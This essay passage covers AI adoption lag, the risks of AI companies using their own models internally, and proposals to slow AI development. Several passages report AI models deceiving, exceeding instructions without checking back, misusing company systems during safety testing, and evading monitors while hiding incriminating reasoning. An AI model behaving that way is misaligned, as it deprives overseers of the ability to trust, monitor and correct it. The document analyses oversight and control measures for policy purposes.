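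The breach came from safety testing, which is normally considered the safe part of a model's development and use. The unintended actions that Anthropic reported in October also happened during evaluations and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

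### A model that OpenAI didn't release

A release check did work two months later. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had been expected to launch in October as a major improvement, especially at working without human help. That same ability to work without human help made the model's faults dangerous.

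The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss to meet its own standard. It also spared customers having to remove a deceptive model after building it into their work.

Deciding not to sell a model doesn't settle whether staff may use it, or whether it may help to build the next one. The second question has become more pressing. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was its first model whose training other models had played a significant role in supervising, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model with a hidden fault could in principle affect its successor this way before either has customers. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both while it develops them internally and once customers have them, but a release check covers only customer use.

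### Minimum safeguards for AI that develops AI

In 2025, after a workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies and government, Clymer, Duan and their co-authors proposed rules that link four safeguards to two thresholds.

| By the time... | Developers should... |
|---|---|
| AI agents automate most internal research and engineering | Thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models; detect agents that seriously misuse computing power |
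| AI agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic levels with little computing power or human help | Quickly tell their government about potentially catastrophic risks; secure models against theft and escape |

They define *adaptation lag* as the delay between a change in what AI can do and the safety measures or rules that deal with it. The term is easy to confuse with adoption lag, but a long adaptation lag uses up the time that a long adoption lag provides. They say governments may not know what an internal model can do, and developers may be unable to test new protections before the next advance. They also note that the American and British AI institutes were then assessing models only before external release and had no way to track models that companies used internally.

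The automation threshold is really a test of dependence. A company has crossed it if giving up its agents would cost more productivity in software research than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Suppose agents multiply output by $U$. Giving them up then costs a share $1-1/U$ of output. If output is proportional to staff, laying off half costs half, so the company crosses the threshold when

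$$1-\frac{1}{U}>\frac{1}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad U>2.$$

The company would reach this point sooner if it could lay off its least productive half. Kwa estimates that Anthropic had probably passed this point by mid-2026, while Anthropic's own August assessment puts the company just short. By either estimate Anthropic is close to it, so little remains of the two years or more that most safety practices take to prepare.

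They present the thresholds as a way to communicate, not as binding triggers. They also think that rapid self-improvement may never happen, which would leave the second threshold hypothetical. The July breach fits their concern about agents misusing a company's computers, whether or not the second threshold is ever reached.

### Which rules now cover internal use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, has covered some internal use since April 2025. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI won't deploy it without adequate safeguards. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but said the policy committed OpenAI to little,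 because it didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

The framework left a larger gap between the two levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model to reach Critical cybersecurity capability. The research model behind the July breach was presumably below that level, so the framework would not have required special safeguards while OpenAI developed it.

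OpenAI has since tightened its practice. eWeek reported that the company admitted in August that its rulebook was out of date. Before staff can widely use an Astra model as a coding agent, the model must pass an alignment evaluation and then go through a period of restricted use. Monitoring alerts people who can stop the model's work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a check at the stage where the trouble behind the July breach began.

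California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, but the accompanying code of practice asks companies to assess risks throughout a model's life. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how it meets both sets of requirements.

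None of these laws makes a company wait before using its own model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026) on the forum LessWrong, proposes one that would. A company would file a fingerprint of the model's exact parameters with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period. The wait would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90. This would create an adoption lag where there is now almost none, and give testers time to find faults that take days to appear. But it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were in safety testing when it happened.

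### A stricter release check can mean more internal use

The more a company relies on its own models, the more work each model does before its release check. Suppose an AI company's agents make 10,000 code changes a day, 12% of them without a person steering or contributing, which is roughly the share Google's figure implies. If staff use a new model for 90 days before its release check, it will have made 108,000 changes on its own by then. Someone may have reviewed many of those changes, but a fault found by the check could have affected any of them.

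If the company then adds 30 days to the check but its engineers keep using the model, the model makes another 36,000 unaided changes. The extra time makes customers safer, but it raises the company's own exposure by a third and means the public learns about the model a month later. A longer check reduces internal risk only if the company also uses the result to decide what staff may do with the model.

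The company will also find it harder to act on a bad result from a check once its research depends on the model. Withdrawing the model would at first mean losing some sales, but later it would slow every project, including the work on a safer replacement. If the company trains its next model before it finishes checking the last one, it may pass on a fault to the new model before anyone knows about it.

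### The advantage of having one organisation in control

A company should, however, find internal use much easier to monitor than public use. It can record everything its agents do, and it can stop them faster than any regulator could stop a faulty triage assistant across a whole country, because it doesn't have to persuade thousands of hospitals first. OpenAI's response to the breach supports this. Within weeks, it isolated the model, delayed training runs and tightened its network controls. For its most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

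Internal use can also make release safer. OpenAI based the monitoring it launched with GPT-6 Astra on the system it had been using internally, so customers benefited from problems its staff had already encountered. If companies released every model without using it internally first, customers such as hospitals would be the first to encounter those problems.

Being able to monitor everything is still different from doing it. OpenAI had full control of its agents in July, but it wasn't running its monitors on them, and the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May. The monitors may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to try, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. (It was also better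 behaved overall, and the evasion showed up mostly in tests designed to provoke it.)

A company may also need outside monitoring, because the people who can pause its agents are often the ones whose research would stop. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI began a pilot in November with Apollo Research, METR and two other groups, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A quarterly report would be far too slow to stop a breach like the one in July, but an evaluator working inside OpenAI in June could have asked why the company monitored its coding agents and not the agents it was testing for hacking ability.

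## Slowing adoption on purpose, and what it costs

A government or a hospital could deliberately slow adoption if safety plans need it to be slow. Economists have modelled when this would be worthwhile. Their answers depend mainly on how people learn about a danger and whether they can stop using the technology once they know.

### A model in which waiting is best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. They call it a disaster if the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. After a disaster, sectors try to switch back, but some can't. For example, schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

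In this model, people learn about the danger just by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate it with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, which would take an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss:

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{r-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{r-g_N}\right].$$

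The sector's output is $Q_N$ with the new technology and $Q_O$ with the old one. The technologies improve at rates $g_N$ and $g_O$, and the discount rate is $r$. The yearly chance of a disaster is $\mu\lambda$, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector can't switch back. If it can't, it loses its old output for good and suffers damage equal to $\delta$ times its new output.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors would be stuck and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because a more powerful technology does more damage, and a sector that is stuck with it suffers that damage every year. (If the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster progress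 calls for faster adoption.)

With 2.6% growth, the formula implies that no sector should adopt for the first 18 years. That is partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters would take a risk for almost no gain. If it started 22% better, the first sectors could adopt after about two years, but full adoption would still take about 35 years.

Left alone, firms adopt too early, because other people bear some of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems, but a single tax for everyone can't change the order. Governments could instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk looks low enough, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

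### A model in which use teaches

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society can discover a danger without using the technology, which Gans (2024) calls "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans instead assumes that people discover harm only through use, and that more use makes discovery more likely. If people can also reverse adoption, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster.

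A small example shows how much these two assumptions matter. Suppose a country's hospitals would gain $100 million a year from a triage assistant, but there is a 30% chance it has a flaw that does $400 million of damage a year, for a net loss of $300 million. The hospitals can all adopt it now or all wait a year, and the example covers only two years. The table shows the expected result in millions of dollars.

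| How people find the flaw | Hospitals can switch it off | Hospitals can't switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Only through a year of use | Adopt now: +50. Wait: 0 | Adopt now: −40. Wait: 0 |
| Through a year of tests, without use | Adopt now: +50. Wait: +70 | Adopt now: −40. Wait: +70 |

If the hospitals adopt the assistant now, they lose an average of $20 million in the first year. In the second year, they gain an average of $70 million if they can switch off a faulty assistant, but lose another $20 million if they can't. When tests can find the flaw, waiting avoids the first year's loss. When only use can find it, the hospitals learn nothing by waiting, so they should never adopt an assistant they can't switch off.

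Adopting now is therefore best only if use is the only way to learn and the hospitals can reverse their decision. But if better safeguards halved the damage to $200 million, adopting now would be best in all four cases.

The example leaves out the option of a small trial. If a one-year trial in a tenth of the hospitals were certain to reveal the flaw, it would be worth $68 million if hospitals could switch the assistant off and $59 million if they couldn't. Both figures are higher than the value of adopting everywhere now when only use can reveal the flaw. Gans's model assumes that a tenth of the use gives only a tenth of the chance of finding the harm, so it doesn't produce this result. That assumption is reasonable for rare faults, but it understates how well trials detect common ones.

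Drug companies test medicines before selling them, and Gans thinks similar testing could work for AI in medicine. Such testing works less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. In schools, for example, a short test might find that AI makes students' work harder to assess but miss the benefits of personal tutoring, which take longer to appear. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn from early use, but leave that question to later work.

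### Piloting early and committing late

A firm can also run a pilot without committing itself. In Tewari's model, the firm earns nothing directly from a pilot, but it learns how to use AI and can lose at most the pilot's cost.

In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, the firm expects the next generation of AI to be 80% better. If a system installed today could capture only 20% of that improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117 units, waiting is worth 0.014, and deploying now loses 0.098. If the installed system could capture 80%, deploying now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

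A pilot is worth running only if its lessons are worth more than it costs. A hospital that learns how to measure ranking errors can use that knowledge with any model, but a polished demonstration of one model may soon be useless. Tewari also recommends deciding beforehand which results would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot.

This advice could help hospitals keep the option to back out, but Tewari's firm considers only its own profits. The flexibility to replace a faulty model also makes early deployment more attractive. And a hospital that can switch suppliers still depends on AI if it has no trained triage nurses.

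### Ways to keep a way out

Hospitals could take several practical measures to shorten detection or response without stopping adoption altogether.

A hospital could limit what the assistant does alone when mistakes could be serious. For example, it could let the assistant move patients up the waiting list by itself but require a nurse to approve any move down. If the assistant wants to move 5% of the hospital group's 1,200 daily patients down, nurses have 60 cases to check. At two minutes each, that takes two hours a day, compared with 40 hours to check everyone. With fewer cases, nurses are more likely to keep reading them properly, and they can catch a wrong move down before it makes a patient wait longer. But this check would miss a woman with chest pain whom the assistant wrongly leaves in the middle of the list.

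The group could help find her by running another company's model on every patient and asking a nurse to check wherever the two models disagree. If the second model costs as much as the first, this would double the group's AI spending of $360 a day. If the second model is already tested and connected, the hospital can also respond faster by switching to it the same day. Neither benefit is certain, since two models trained on similar records may underrate the same patients.

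Developing real alternatives to the leading kind of AI may also require public money. Gans warns that markets tend to develop too few kinds of AI. Nuclear power is a precedent. Military needs shaped the choice of early reactors, and those reactors influenced later designs, even though other designs might have been safer. Gans suggests funding research into alternatives before anyone knows whether the leading kind is harmful.

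The hospital could also rehearse withdrawing the assistant by switching it off for one shift a month while extra staff stand by. The hospital would then respond faster to a real fault, because nurses would have practised taking over and managers would know how many nurses they need. It would also notice sooner if skills were fading. The rehearsal carries some risk, so the hospital should start on a quiet shift.

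If such preparation halved the share of sectors that can't switch back, from 50% to 25%, full adoption could safely come nearly ten years sooner with 2.6% growth, according to Acemoglu and Lensman's formula. Someone who wants AI's benefits quickly therefore has a good reason to pay for rehearsals.

Finally, managers could make each expansion depend on evidence. For example, a second department could connect the assistant once the first has checked 3,000 rankings without finding a mistake, which would take about 20 days. This limits how many patients a fault could affect while people look for it. It also speeds up the response if managers have already agreed what would make them stop. But it doesn't help people find faults sooner, and rare faults may take longer to appear with fewer patients.

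### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

AI companies have proposed slowing the technology itself. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control by building it.

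They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, its perplexity over $n$ words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gave the right word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower score. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.)

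The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if they didn't. Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh for an opening proposal, but nobody has set these limits yet, so no company could break them.

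Publishing the scores was useful in itself. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures of progress and thanks OpenAI for sharing information that could help its rivals. A METR researcher quoted there thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, since much recent progress appears to come from using computers more efficiently.

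Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning teaches the model skills such as writing code and solving science problems, and perplexity doesn't measure those gains. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put the computing power into reinforcement learning instead, making the model more capable without changing its official score.

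OpenAI's proposal would limit what models can do but not how people use them. A triage assistant well below the limit could still reach 1,000 hospitals in one night, and nurses could still stop checking it. A limit on capability would help more inside AI companies, where a new model can go into use almost as soon as it exists. It would also avoid a larger shock later, as long as companies stopped improving their models.

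### Agreeing to slow down

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Shared rules would spread that burden among companies, but competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, because such agreements may leave customers with worse products or higher prices.

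On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to worry about any joint limit.

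Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman also supports independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The US Chamber of Commerce surveyed antitrust experts on the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

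Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which each company adopts the common limits on its own. That might be easier to defend in court than a contract, but a company could also abandon its limit more easily. A limit set by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

Someone would still have to check that companies comply. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so they can verify safety practices and report incidents. This would help only with companies that let evaluators in. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to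 get every leading developer to agree.

If only the leading American companies stopped, the pause might not last long. If open models stayed five to seven months behind, they would reach the limit within months. They might take longer if their developers rely on learning from the leaders, but a limit with important exceptions would gain much less time than one everyone obeyed.

### The case against slowing down

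Slowing AI down also delays its benefits. Gans argues that we already have important evidence of these benefits, such as studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially less skilled or experienced ones, while many of its harms remain uncertain. Waymo's low injury rate is the clearest sign that delay can lead to avoidable injuries. A hospital that waits for perfect evidence before adopting an AI assistant for triage may likewise leave patients with a system that makes more mistakes.

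This objection is strongest when a trial is easy to reverse and testing can't answer the important questions. It is weaker when the harm appears late or people can't easily undo it, as when nurses lose their triage skills.

Slowing adoption can also leave defenders with worse tools than attackers. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital that has never used it, and a ban on AI in hospitals would stop technicians from using it to find security holes but wouldn't stop the criminal. Hacking therefore doesn't fit Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that only sectors using the new technology suffer its damage, which implies that a sector can keep itself safe by waiting.

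A good rule would therefore set different requirements for different uses of AI within the same hospital. Technicians could start using AI immediately to look for security holes, on a copy of the records system without patient data. An AI assistant that decides the order in which patients see a doctor should have to pass a trial first, and the hospital should keep enough trained nurses to replace it.
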